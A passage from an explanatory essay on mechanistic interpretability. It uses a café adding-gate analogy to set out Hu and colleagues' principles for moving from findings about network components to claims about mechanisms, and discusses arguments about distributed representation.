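| 0 and 1 | no | off | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | yes | on | 2 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | yes | off | 3 | 3 |
| 2 and 2 | yes | off | 4 | 4 |
| 1 and 3 | yes | on | 4 | 2 |

The gate switches on when both numbers are odd, and it carries a 1 to the next binary place. Neither the recordings nor the removal could have revealed this in the first week. "Both numbers are odd" is still only part of the answer, because what the gate does also depends on what it is connected to. It carries a 1 only if something in the next place adds it, and the same gate wired to two doors and a bell would be part of a burglar alarm.

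### Six principles for going further

Hu and colleagues propose principles for getting from a finding about a part to a claim about a mechanism. The first is about measurement and applies to all the others. Each principle appears below as a question, with what it would mean for the café's gate.

| Principle | Question | For the gate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | How much does the finding depend on the way researchers measured? | Was anyone ordering more than one cup? |
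| 1 | Is this the right kind of part to explain the behaviour? | Should we study one gate or the whole adder? |
| 2 | Does the system use the information in the part? | Does anything receive the gate's output? |
| 3 | What does the part do, beyond making a difference? | Does it detect customers or carry a 1? |
| 4 | How do the roles of the parts depend on one another? | Where does the 1 go? |
| 5 | What stays the same in other versions of the system? | Do adders with different gates also carry? |

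Neural network research provides examples of each problem. Researchers can test a component by replacing its activity with activity from a different input, but the result can depend on how they corrupted the input and how they measured success. Language models also encode grammatical properties that they don't need for the task they were trained on, so the earlier warning about decoding information from brains applies to them too.

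When researchers disable attention heads (components of a transformer's attention layers), later components can partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies from input to input. The measured effect therefore combines what the head did with how the rest of the network reacted. To separate the two, Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state in advance what operation a part performs and then predict which later quantities should change and which should not. The experimenter at the café could have used her label to predict that the gate would be on for orders of one and two cups, and she would have found it off.

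Under the last principle, researchers start again if the individual components differ between versions of a network while the algorithm stays the same, because the component was probably the wrong thing to describe. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the components changed across training stages, tasks and model sizes but the algorithm did not.

These precautions are sensible, but Hu and colleagues support them with examples of earlier inferences that went wrong, and don't test whether researchers who follow them produce better explanations. They also don't explain when to stop. A researcher can always examine another level or another version of the system, and they say only that the search needn't cover every level.

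There is also some evidence for readable units. Hu and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Bau and colleagues, who found units in image networks that had a recognisable meaning and affected behaviour when manipulated. The adder, too, can be explained completely by its parts. The experimenter made the mistake of stopping after one gate and one week of orders, but anyone who knows what each gate does and how the gates connect can predict every total and explain why it comes out that way.

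### What each argument rules out

Only one claim in these arguments would, if true, count against every explanation by parts, namely that nothing smaller than the whole function represents anything in a fully distributed network. Ramsey and colleagues built the 16-sentence network to display distributed storage, but it isn't fully distributed, since some of its connections matter only for fish. The example with three memories shows that one can sometimes say what each memory contributes even when every weight serves every memory.

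The argument about beliefs counts against a particular choice of parts. If it succeeds, one shouldn't look in such a network for a separate state for each sentence it gets right, but one could still look for combinations of hidden units or for a rule that covers many sentences. The contingency of a unit's content, drift in brains and the disagreement between dictionaries also count against particular choices of parts. Each is a reason to describe something more stable than the individual cell, neuron or feature. They can't show that no stable choice exists, because there is always another to try, but each choice that fails makes it more reasonable to doubt that the next will work.

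Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that the same words make up "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". Like the café's gate, this is an objection only to stopping at a list of parts. In both cases the list has the right parts but leaves out how they are connected or arranged.
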